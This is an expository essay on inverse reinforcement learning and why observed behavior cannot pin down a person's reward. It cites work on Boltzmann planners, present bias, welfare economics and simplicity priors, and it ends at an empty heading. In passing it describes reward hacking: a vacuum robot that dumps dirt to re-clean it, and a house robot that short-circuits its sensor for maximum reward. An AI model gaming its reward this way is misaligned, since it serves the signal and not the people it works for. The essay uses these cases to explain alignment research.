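# Why human behavior does not determine human reward, and where a learner's beliefs about it settle

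## What it means to learn a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which assigns numerical scores to outcomes, and an algorithm looks for behavior that earns a high score. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from recorded behavior. Ng and Russell first stated this problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), though economists had long been solving versions of it under another name. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) describes typical uses, such as a labor economist inferring workers' preferences from their choices between job offers, or an engineer looking for a reward that would reproduce a log of expert helicopter flights.

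Learning a reward from behavior is appealing partly because people write rewards badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook case in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for each act of cleaning up dirt, and the robot gets the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Copying the person's behavior avoids this problem, but a copy is of little use when the machine has to work somewhere new or do better than the person did. If the machine is meant to serve the person, the inferred reward also has to match what the person wants. A reward can reproduce the person's behavior well enough for imitation and still fail to do this.

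### The parts of the problem

A *state* is the situation a person is in, and an *action* is something they can do there. Actions lead to new states, sometimes partly by chance. The states, the actions and the rules for moving between states make up the environment. A *reward function*, R, represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each action in each state. Rewards arrive over time, and their total usually gives less weight to later ones, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

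A *policy* is a rule that determines an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its value is the expected discounted reward from following it. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value, and the *regret* of a policy is the difference between the optimal value and its own. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

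Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term *planner* for whatever turns a person's wants into actions. The planner maps the person's reward function to their policy, and it includes all their biases and errors, such as forgetfulness or a habit of looking only one step ahead. A person is then a *planner-reward pair*, and their behavior is what the planner produces from the reward. An observer sees only the behavior, so to infer the reward, they have to assume something about the planner. This assumption is the *assumed planner*, which much of the literature calls a behavioral model or human model.

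According to Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most algorithms use one of three assumed planners. The simplest is the optimal planner, under which the person always takes an action with the highest Q. A *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a in state s) = exp(b·Q(s, a)) / [sum of exp(b·Q(s, a′)) over every available action a′]

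Here b measures consistency. At b = 0 the person picks at random, and as b grows the choices approach the optimal ones. Under *maximum causal entropy*, the person maximizes reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for the randomness of their own policy. The same exponential formula then applies, with 1/α in place of b and Q replaced by a "soft" version that allows for the person's later randomness. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with a traveler who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with connections that are easy to miss. A traveler who expects to make mistakes may sensibly take the direct train, whereas a Boltzmann-rational traveler scores both routes as if they would make no mistakes later.

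Economists derive the same formula from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the person chooses perfectly, but each option's appeal includes a random shock that only the person can see. Kang proves that, when the scales are matched, this model and maximum causal entropy give identical choice probabilities for the same reward. An observer therefore cannot tell from any record of choices whether the randomness is in how the person chooses, as in maximum causal entropy, or in what the person momentarily wants, as in the economists' models.

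None of these planners accurately describes people, whose errors are often systematic. A model is *misspecified* when it does not contain the process that produced the data. Skalse and Abate think some misspecification is unavoidable outside very narrow domains.

### Cake or fruit

Suppose a person regularly passes a counter that offers cake and fruit, and takes cake 80% of the time. A learner watches and must then decide which of the two to stock from now on.

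Let d be the true value of cake minus the true value of fruit. Let t be a pull of temptation, which makes the person likelier to take cake but is no part of the reward. If the person is Boltzmann-rational apart from the temptation, the exponential formula for two options reduces to

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(d + t)))

The reward is d, and b and t describe the planner. The standard Boltzmann-rational planner is the case t = 0. The learner should stock cake if d is positive and fruit if d is negative. If it stocks the wrong one, the person loses |d| in reward at each serving.

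A frequency of 80% means odds of four to one, so b(d + t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The value of d that a learner infers from this depends on the planner it assumes. A learner that assumes an optimal planner must conclude that d = 0, because someone who always took the better option would split their choices only if the two were worth the same. With b = 1 and no temptation, the Boltzmann-rational planner gives d = 1.39. Maximum causal entropy with α = 1 gives the same value, because a single choice has no later mistakes to account for.

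### From choices to a posterior

A learner usually has a list of observed choices and not a complete policy. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the list as evidence. The learner starts with a prior, P(R), which says how plausible each reward function was beforehand, and multiplies it by the probability of the choices under that reward:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₖ | sₖ, R)

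Rescaling this product so that the probabilities sum to one gives the *posterior*, the learner's probability distribution over hypotheses after seeing the data. The product is valid only if the person's policy stays the same throughout. A posterior *concentrates* when almost all its probability falls in an ever smaller region as data accumulate.

Ramachandran and Amir wanted a distribution over reward functions because choosing a single one is often arbitrary. In their four-state example, at least three sensible reward functions, each with its high value in a different state, explain the same policy. They also showed that the best policy under this uncertainty is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. The value of any fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards, so its average value over the possible reward functions equals its value under the average reward function. At the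 counter, the learner should therefore stock cake when the posterior mean of d is above zero.

Every factor P(a | s, R) in the product assumes something about the planner, because it specifies how a person with reward R behaves. Armstrong and Mindermann write the likelihood of a policy given a reward as a sum over planners, each weighted by its prior probability. They point out that the sum is undefined until someone chooses those weights, which Bayes' rule cannot supply from the reward alone.

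Suppose the learner considers only d = 1 and d = −1, thinks them equally likely, and sees the person choose cake eight times and fruit twice. If it assumes b = 1 and t = 0, each cake multiplies the odds on d = 1 by e (about 2.72) and each fruit divides them by e, so the odds that the person prefers cake are e⁶, or about 400 to 1. If it assumes b = 1 and t = 2 instead, a person with d = 1 would take cake 95% of the time and a person with d = −1 would take it 73% of the time. Eight out of ten fits the lower figure better, so the same ten choices now give odds of nearly 4 to 1 that the person prefers fruit.

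An *assistance game* places this inference inside a shared task. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. Both know the prior over θ, but only the human sees the value of θ. A robot that learns its owner wants coffee gets better at serving the owner, without coming to want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its posterior over θ. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to a human who acts optimally as if alone, but a human who knows that the robot is watching can often do better by giving up some reward in order to teach. The robot still needs an assumed planner because the likelihood it uses to update depends on the human's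 whole policy, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes explicit. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies the framework to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters. The off-switch game, in which a robot chooses whether to let a person switch it off, is a much smaller example.

### What the choices leave open

A reward is *non-identifiable* when the data do not determine it, however much there is. The *identified set* contains all the hypotheses that fit unlimited data equally well. How much non-identifiability matters depends on how the hypotheses in the set differ. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes harmless ambiguity from ambiguity that better experiments can remove.

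Amin and Singh call the harmless kind of ambiguity representational. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change what an optimal agent does, just as a salary is the same in dollars or cents. Neither does adding the same constant to every state's reward, at least when the agent cannot affect how long the task lasts. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also include the flat reward function, which gives every state the same reward. No experiment can rule it out, because it makes all behavior optimal.

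*Potential shaping* is a less obvious change of the same sort. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Whatever the agent gains on entering a state it loses, after discounting, on leaving. Over a whole path everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which no policy can affect. Designers use this method, called reward shaping, to guide a learning agent with extra rewards along the way. If the vacuum robot's bonus for clean floors were a shaping bonus, the robot would lose on dumping exactly what it had gained by cleaning, and the loop would earn nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that such additions always preserve the optimal policy, and that any change beyond these and positive rescaling can change it in some environment.

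How much ambiguity remains in a single environment depends on the assumed planner. An optimal agent's behavior reveals which actions are best but not by how much. Skalse and Abate show that Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy behavior, with the consistency parameter known, determines the reward except for potential shaping and changes that shift reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected reward. Such behavior reveals even the scale of the reward, because the frequency of mistakes depends on how much reward is at stake. With b fixed at 1, choosing cake 80% of the time implies that d + t is 1.39, and choosing it 90% of the time implies that d + t is 2.20. An optimal agent would choose cake every time in both cases.

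Amin and Singh call the other kind of ambiguity experimental. It arises when an agent's environment never requires a choice that would distinguish between possible rewards. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Either x is the only rewarding square, or another square, y, also has some value and the agent collects it whenever it lies on a shortest path. Moving the walls can distinguish these possibilities. In one rearranged maze, the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that y has value and gives some idea of how much.

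An experimenter with complete control over the environment can learn much more about the agent's reward. Amin and Singh's procedure first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, discarding half the candidates each time, until it finds the best and worst states. It then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble on those two, adjusting the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the error allowed. A single environment can be far less informative. In simulations on 100-square grids with a top reward of 10, even the best single-maze method misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5 on average. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) observe in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the original assistance game has the same weakness, because the human and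 robot share only one environment.

This strong result depends on the agent being optimal. Each test treats a choice of one state over another as proof that the chosen state is worth at least as much. That inference fails for a tempted person at the counter and for anyone who misjudges the odds of a gamble. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of ambiguity, between preference and bias. Watching the person in more environments may not remove it, and favoring simple explanations does not resolve it either. Offering the person ten more desserts would give the learner ten more sums of value and temptation. To separate value from temptation in any of them, the learner needs a *normative assumption* about what counts as a preference or a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply.

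## How the same choices fit different preferences and biases

### Four explanations of one frequency

Taking cake 80% of the time requires only that b(d + t) = ln 4, or about 1.386. This is one equation with three unknowns (consistency b, cake's extra value d and temptation t), so it has many solutions. Four of them are:

| Explanation | b | t | d | Better to stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cake more, feels no temptation | 1 | 0 | 1.386 | Cake |
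| Likes cake slightly more, chooses more consistently | 2 | 0 | 0.693 | Cake |
| Likes fruit more, often gives in to temptation | 1 | 2 | −0.614 | Fruit |
| Likes fruit more, tends to pick what they like less | −1 | 0 | −1.386 | Fruit |

Each explanation gives cake a probability of 0.8 and fruit a probability of 0.2. If the learner watches n choices and k of them are cake, the likelihood under all four is

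0.8ᵏ × 0.2ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The likelihood of the observed choices is the same under every explanation, so it cancels out of the posterior. However many choices the learner observes, it gives the four explanations the same relative probabilities it started with.

The choices are evidence against some combinations of b, t and d. A person with b = 1, t = 0 and d = −0.614, for example, would take cake only 35% of the time. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the combinations for which b(d + t) is 1.386. But for any d and any nonzero b, setting t = 1.386/b − d fits the choices perfectly. The identified set therefore contains every possible value of d. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a similar result for behavior in general.

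The learner's choice of what to stock then depends on its prior. A learner that gives the four explanations equal weight has a posterior mean of 0.02 for d, so it stocks cake. A learner that starts with 30% on temptation and divides the rest equally among the other three has a posterior mean of −0.02, so it stocks fruit. The two would still disagree however many choices they watched.

The two explanations in which the person likes cake more differ only in scale. The difference matters only when the learner has to weigh the person's reward against something else. If stocking cake carried an extra penalty of 1 on the same scale, cake would be worth stocking at d = 1.386 but not at d = 0.693. The other two explanations reverse the preference. Most people would dismiss the one with b = −1 as absurd and take the one with temptation seriously. That judgment is sensible, but it comes from what they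 already know about people, since both explanations fit these choices equally well.

### Discounting and present bias

Economists met the same problem in decisions whose good and bad effects arrive at different times. A person who eats cake may care little about the later consequences, or may care about them and fail to act on it. In the standard model of *present bias*, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, an immediate reward counts in full and a reward n steps away counts for βγⁿ of its value, where γ is the ordinary discount factor and β is at most 1. When β is below 1, the person gives the present extra weight relative to all later times.

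Suppose that cake tastes better than fruit by an amount u but leaves the person sluggish in the afternoon, which lowers their reward by 2.5. Let b and γ both be 1. The log odds of choosing cake are then u − 2.5β, and these must again equal 1.386. If the person has no present bias (β = 1), u is 3.886, and cake is better overall by 1.386. If β is 0.2, the person counts the later loss as only 0.5, so u is 1.886. Cake is then worse overall by 0.614 when the loss is counted in full. These two cases are the untempted cake lover and the tempted fruit lover from the table. The fruit lover's temptation of 2 now comes from ignoring 80% of the afternoon's loss.

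Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that an analyst can always do this. They consider a person who makes a series of choices over a fixed number of periods, with the random shocks to each option's appeal that economists usually assume. The analyst knows how each action changes the person's state and how often the person takes each action in each state. The analyst also sets the reward of one reference action to zero. The proof works backward:

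1. In the last period there is no future to consider, so the log odds of the choices directly give the immediate rewards.
2. From these rewards the analyst can calculate what it is worth to enter the last period in each state.
3. One period earlier, the log odds equal the difference in immediate reward plus βγ times the difference in expected future value. The analyst picks any β and γ, subtracts the future part, and takes whatever remains as the immediate reward.
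4. The analyst repeats this until the first period.

Every pair of β and γ leads to exactly one reward function, and every one of these reward functions fits the choices perfectly.

The version without present bias is older. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, credit it to a 1994 lemma by John Rust and a 2002 proposition by Magnac and Thesmar. The proposition implies that data on choices and states can never refute the unrestricted model. Researchers usually respond by fixing the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95. Abbring and Daljord point out that they often do so without much economic justification.

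The problem arises because there are more unknowns than independent choice probabilities. With ten states and three actions, the choices supply 20 such probabilities. Even if the analyst knows how the environment works and fixes one reference reward in each state, 20 rewards and a discount factor remain unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) also gives a reward that always fits: the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes each action. At the counter, this assigns −0.22 to cake and −1.61 to fruit, which differ by 1.386 as required. With this reward, every state has a future value of zero, so the discount factor makes no difference.

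Such a reward can predict badly when the environment changes, because it includes the consequences each action had in the old one. Suppose a new cake tastes the same but has no effect on the afternoon. The person without present bias would now take cake 98% of the time and the person with β = 0.2 would take it 87%, but the logarithmic reward still predicts 80%.

### What exclusion restrictions add

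The new cake is an example of what economists call an *exclusion restriction*. The analyst finds two situations in which an action has different later consequences and assumes that its immediate reward is the same in both. Any difference in the person's behavior must then come from how much they care about the future. When removing a later cost of 2.5 raises the share of cake from 80% to 87%, the log odds rise by 0.5, so βγ must be 0.2.

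Abbring and Daljord describe a case from American drug insurance. Patients paid 25% of their additional drug costs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, then 100% until the total reached $5,726. A patient who ignores the future cuts back only after crossing the $2,510 threshold, while one who looks ahead and is close to it late in the year cuts back before reaching it. To infer from this behavior how much patients discount the future, the analyst assumes that a prescription is worth the same to a patient at every spending level below the threshold.

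Abbring and Daljord prove that an exclusion restriction generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, once the analyst rules out values very close to 1. Many applied researchers have assumed that this kind of evidence determines it uniquely. In one example with three states, 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same data exactly. This can happen because the person's response depends both on how much they care about the future and on how much future value is at stake, which itself depends on the discount factor. Someone who cares little about a large difference can therefore behave the same way as someone who cares a lot about a small one. Some problems do yield a single discount factor, including many in which the person only decides when to stop. Exclusion restrictions also have implications that data can refute, unlike the unrestricted model, but an analyst who adopts one has assumed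 something about the reward in order to learn the rest of it.

Present bias is harder to identify. In the cake example, βγ = 0.2 fits a person with β = 0.2 and γ = 1, who is better off with fruit. It also fits a person with β = 1 and γ = 0.2, who really cares little about the afternoon and is better off with cake by 1.886 − 0.5 = 1.386. The same measured impatience is a bias in the first person and a preference in the second, so the learner should stock different things for them.

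To separate β from γ, the analyst needs at least three periods, so that the person's plans can involve a trade-off between two future times. Abbring and colleagues show that if people correctly foresee their own future present bias, two suitable exclusion restrictions usually leave only a finite number of possible pairs. Even then, the analyst can estimate the product βγ precisely but β and γ individually only poorly, because they play nearly interchangeable roles in the equations. Abbring and colleagues illustrate this with simulations of a three-period model in which they know that only one pair is correct. Unlimited data would identify that pair, but a realistic sample may fall far short of doing so.

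Fang and Wang proposed exclusion restrictions for this purpose in 2015, in a study of women's decisions about mammograms. Their model also allowed people to underestimate their future present bias. According to Abbring and colleagues, Fang and Wang's main identification claim has no implications for the model, and its proof is incorrect and incomplete, though the model may still be identifiable. They suggest looking for evidence closer to the preference reversals that define present bias, in which people change their preferences as the moment of choice approaches.

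### What a change of mind reveals

In Richard Thaler's classic example of a reversal, some people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. Present bias explains this, since β affects only the comparison that involves today. Thaler's subjects answer both questions at the same time, which makes this a *static* reversal. In a *dynamic* reversal, the person ranks the same two options once in advance and again when the time comes. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) reports both kinds in experiments.

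A dynamic reversal, in which a person makes a plan and does not keep to it, can occur without any bias, even though it looks like direct evidence of one. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20% did when the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2021) show in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* that people with no bias could produce these figures.

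In their example, each person has a 20% chance of feeling overfull on the day and craving something healthy, in which case the healthy snack is better by 5. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is better by 1. Someone who does not yet know how they will feel should choose the healthy snack, because the unhealthy one has an expected advantage of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. Suppose 38% of people do not know in advance how they will feel and the other 62% do. In advance, all of the first group and a fifth of the second choose the healthy snack, about 50% of people in total. On the day, everyone knows how they feel, and 20% choose it. Everyone who switches goes from healthy to unhealthy, so even the lopsided pattern of switching that Read and van Leeuwen observed does not require a bias.

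Strack and Taubinsky prove that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. Their main theorem covers options that lie along a line, such as amounts of work to do today. It assumes that on the day, the person has one favorite and likes options less the further they are from it. Any choice between two options qualifies. If the analyst sees the person's complete ranking in advance, the data rule out unbiased planning only when the person ranks some pair of options one way in advance and is certain to rank them the opposite way on the day. A strong tendency to reverse is not enough. If a person plans to eat fruit and then prefers cake on 99 days out of 100, the analyst can suppose that cake is better by 1 on those days and fruit is better by 100 on the remaining day. Fruit is then better by 0.01 on average, so it is the right plan.

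A critic could fairly call a day like that far-fetched. The theorem concerns what the data alone can exclude, and an analyst willing to limit how much tastes vary can exclude more. But the snack example needs only a fivefold difference in stakes, and Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of this type whose data contain a reversal that is certain. They also cite evidence that stable differences between people explain only a small part of the variation in how people revise their choices, so changing tastes and new information could explain much of the rest.

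The same problem affects attempts to measure the size of a bias. Strack and Taubinsky imagine a worker who has to divide one unit of effort between two dates. In advance the worker chooses an even split, but on the first date does 45% of the work on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. They then estimate β, which measures the bias, under different assumptions about what the worker learns in the meantime and how quickly the cost of effort rises. All of the estimates match the data exactly. The usual assumptions about learning give 0.82 or 0.67, depending on the cost of effort, while others give values from 0.15, an extreme present bias, to 8.17, an extreme bias toward the future.

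Strack and Taubinsky find that adding data on whether people pay to commit to a plan does not solve the problem either. But they also find that an analyst can measure the bias under some conditions, roughly when something, such as money far in the future, has the same value to the person at both choices. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) reports that it is very hard to work out what inconsistent preferences imply for a single observed path of choices.

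The explanation determines which choice a learner should respect. Letting people choose again left them worse off if they switched snacks because of present bias, but better off if they switched because they had learned how they felt.

### Welfare when choices may be mistakes

Economists who study welfare face this question because they want to say which policies make people better off. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) gives the example of a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anesthetics, and would choose to do so now, but asks for them during labor. Two explanations fit her behavior and lead to opposite advice. She may have had *projection bias*, which means that she underestimated how much her preferences would change with her condition. In that case, her later choice is the one to respect. Or she may have a self-control problem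 and wish that she could keep to her plan through the pain, in which case the best policy is to commit her to her earlier choice.

Kőszegi and Rabin think economists can often tell such theories apart by looking at other behavior about which the theories make different predictions. Projection bias implies that people's predictions depend on how they feel when they make them. Suppose hungry people bet that they will later order a full meal, people who have just eaten bet on an appetizer, and what they eventually order depends only on how hungry they are at the time. Self-control would then be a poor explanation. Giordano and colleagues found something similar when they asked heroin addicts, using real money and real drugs, how much they valued a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those in withdrawal, although the future situation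 was the same for both groups.

Bets can also reveal that someone misjudges their self-control. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a person who always bets that she will exercise, always watches television instead, and would commit herself to exercising if she could. She loses money every time, so she is evidently wrong about what she will do. The test fails if she watches television only 75% of the time, because she might then be betting on exercise to give herself a reason to do it. Kőszegi and Rabin say they have found no way to infer her beliefs in such cases. The beliefs of the person at the counter, who takes cake 80% of the time, would be just as hard to infer.

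Even when people make no mistakes, their choices can also fail to reveal what is best for them. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) point out in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that well-being can depend on the options a person turned down as well as the one they took. Suppose that having only fruit available is worth 3 to someone, taking cake when both are available is worth 2, and taking fruit while resisting the cake is worth 1. This person rationally takes the cake whenever both are available, but would be better off if the counter stocked only fruit. An observer who only sees them choose from the full counter cannot learn this, because the value of having only fruit never affects that choice.

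Asking the person which counter they would prefer may not help. Someone might decline to have the cake removed because they wrongly expect to resist it, or because they would hate to admit that they cannot. Only the first reason involves a mistake, but Kőszegi and Rabin note that in simple settings both lead to the same behavior. They conclude more generally that any behavior, combined with any claim about what is good for the person, is consistent with perfect rationality. In their most extreme example, a person avoids a painful death whenever she has the choice but would be happiest if someone imposed it on her. We need common sense to reject this possibility, because her choices are consistent with it.

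Kőszegi and Rabin argue that since even the standard theory relies on assumptions that economists cannot test by observing choices, economists may as well replace the assumption of perfect rationality with more realistic ones about the mistakes people make. They can then still infer people's preferences from behavior, even when people fail to act on those preferences.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) define welfare in terms of the choices themselves, without a hidden utility function. One option is *unambiguously chosen* over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances of the choice. These circumstances, such as the timing of the decision or which option is the default, may affect what a person does, but a planner would not count them as part of the outcome. Bernheim and Rangel prove that under weak assumptions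 this relation has no cycles, so a planner can use it to rank options. They also show that no other criterion can settle more comparisons without sometimes overruling the person's choices.

This approach rules out the person with b = −1 by definition. Someone who always took cake over fruit would count as better off with cake, with no hidden liking for fruit to discover. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether people have preferences apart from their choices, as Kőszegi and Rabin think they do. The approach also does not rank options when choices conflict. If a person picks fruit in advance and cake on the day, neither is unambiguously chosen. An economist can break the tie by disregarding one of the choices, but there are reasons to keep each. The early choice is free of the impulses that seem to undermine self-control, but people may fully appreciate a reward only when it is in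 front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say that choice patterns alone cannot resolve this. Using their criterion, the learner could rule out replacing the cake with stale bread that the person never touches when cake is available, but could not determine whether to stock cake or fruit for someone who sometimes takes each.

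## Why a preference for simple explanations does not find the true reward

The choices at the counter are consistent with both a liking for cake and a weakness for it, so the learner has to use its prior to tell them apart. Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a theory to data, because infinitely many curves pass through any set of points. They usually choose the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference, known as Occam's razor, would not lead a learner to a person's true reward. They prove part of this claim and conjecture the rest.

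### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows how the environment works and knows the person's entire policy π. It can therefore predict what the person would do in every situation, and more observation would add no information. The learner only has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R. A planner-reward pair is *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π, which means that someone with that planner and reward would behave exactly as this person does.

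For convenience, the paper assumes that the policy is deterministic and that rewards lie between −1 and 1. The person at the counter can still take cake 80% of the time under a deterministic policy if the state includes the day of the week. For example, they could take cake from Monday to Thursday and fruit on Friday.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in Theorem 1 that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into π. Their proof uses a planner that outputs π no matter which reward it receives, which they call the *indifferent* planner. The theorem also states that if a given planner can produce π, then some reward makes it do so, which is true by definition. Perfect knowledge of a person's policy therefore rules out no reward, so the person might love cake, hate it, or care only about the weather.

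The theorem still applies if the learner asks the person what they want, because an answer is an action and the person's policy already includes it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's work as one reason to learn from interactive feedback instead of demonstrations. Feedback may well be more informative in practice, but some planner still produces it from some reward, and a learner that knows nothing about the planner cannot interpret it.

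### Half of the worst possible loss

A learner that cannot identify the reward might still look for a policy that is tolerable whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann show how little this can achieve, using a theorem from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). That paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studies machines whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reading. If every kind of error is possible, the robot cannot conclude that it should leave the shower and bake cakes, because the reading for cakes might be the false one.

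Their proof pairs each possible reward with its opposite. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, where the person's policy takes the place of the faulty signal, the argument goes as follows:

1. Take any reward R and its negative, −R. If the learner's own policy has value V under R, it has value −V under −R.
2. Under R, the learner's regret is the best achievable value minus V. Under −R, its regret is V minus the worst achievable value under R.
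3. These two regrets add up to the best value minus the worst, whatever the learner does. At least one of them must be half of that total or more.

The theorem follows from choosing the R with the widest gap between the best and worst policies. For every policy the learner could adopt, there is a reward under which that policy's regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

At the counter, suppose that d, the value of cake minus the value of fruit, could be anything from −1 to 1. A learner that always stocks cake loses 1 per serving if d is −1. A learner that tosses a coin each day to choose between them loses at most 1/2 per serving on average, and no rule can guarantee a smaller loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar result for any sufficiently varied set of possible rewards. In its example, the reward may be in either of two states,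 and an agent can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the reward it could have had.

Only a learner that hedges can keep the loss down to half. One that settles on R and maximizes it will follow the worst possible policy if the true reward is −R. But the theorem covers only the worst case and gives no probability for it. To assign one, the learner needs a prior over planner-reward pairs, and a preference for simplicity is the most general prior available.

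### Measuring simplicity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. A record of a thousand weeks of cake from Monday to Thursday and fruit on Friday has low complexity, because a line or two of code can print it. A record of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. A simplicity prior gives an object of complexity K a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves its starting probability.

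No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a learner with this prior is an idealization. Real machine-learning systems instead favor simple models through *regularization*, a penalty on complicated ones. Armstrong first made the argument in a blog post. In an introductory note to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, the researcher Rohin Shah warns that the proof applies only to Kolmogorov complexity, but he takes it to suggest that other kinds of regularization would fail too.

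A learner with limited data has to guess what the person will do in situations it has not yet seen, and preferring simple policies is a reasonable way to guess. The paper skips this step. The preference becomes a problem later, when the learner has the policy and tries to infer the reward behind it.

### Explanations that cost almost nothing

In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs, which they call *degenerate*, that are very close to this minimum complexity, and a fourth that is about as complex as the true pair.

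| Pair | Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Outputs π whatever the reward is | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and follows a routine |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Wants cake until Thursday and fruit on Friday, and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Dislikes everything they choose and always chooses it |
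| Sign-flipped | Reverses the reward, then acts as the true planner would | The negative of the true reward | Wants the opposite of what they really want |

Suppose a programmer already has the shortest program for the policy. They can get the indifferent pair by adding an instruction to ignore the reward and a function that always returns zero. The greedy pair needs a reward function that runs the policy's program and checks whether the action matches, plus a planner that loops over the actions and keeps the best. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs to this. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* likewise observes of the greedy construction that a utility function rewarding whatever the agent did is only a constant amount more complex than the behavior.

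The length of these additions does not depend on how complicated the person is. If the policy takes a billion bits to describe, each degenerate pair takes perhaps a few hundred more. Armstrong and Mindermann state in Proposition 7 that all three are among the simplest pairs compatible with the policy.

None of the three would help a machine that is trying to assist the person. The zero reward provides no guidance. A machine that maximized the greedy pair's reward would try to keep the person doing exactly what they do now, mistakes included, and one that maximized the anti-greedy pair's reward would try to get them to do anything else.

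The sign-flipped pair differs in that it is built from the true pair rather than from the policy alone. If the person likes fruit but gives in to temptation, the reward in the sign-flipped pair favors cake by the same amount, and the planner reverses this preference before temptation acts on it. The two reversals cancel out, so the behavior is unchanged. Flipping the signs again restores the original pair, so neither pair's description can be longer than the other's by more than the length of the instruction to flip the signs. This result, Proposition 8, holds for every compatible pair, including the true one.

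### From bits to odds

Suppose the true pair is 100 bits longer than the greedy pair. The odds against it then start at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁰ to 1, and observing behavior doesn't change them, because both pairs fit the behavior equally well. A hundred bits is only about a dozen characters of plain text, and a description of how one person's judgment goes wrong would surely need more.

The odds between the true pair and its sign-flipped version are much closer. If their descriptions differ in length by two bits, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of the shorter one. If these were the only two candidates and the true pair were shorter, the learner's average reward function would be 0.8R − 0.2R = 0.6R, and maximizing 0.6R is the same as maximizing R. But which version is shorter may depend on a convention. Some programmers describe behavior as maximizing rewards and others as minimizing costs.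 In a language built around costs, the version with the minus signs may be shorter. The same calculation then gives −0.6R, and the learner tries to give the person the opposite of what they want.

Physics also has rival theories that no data can separate. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, another post by Armstrong, compares general relativity with a theory in which angels push everything around exactly as general relativity predicts. Their relative odds never change, but this does no harm, because an engineer gets the same answers from either one. The ambiguity does matter for a machine that acts on a person's preferences, because a pair and its sign-flipped version make identical predictions about the person but imply opposite actions for the machine.

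### Whether the true pair is really more complex

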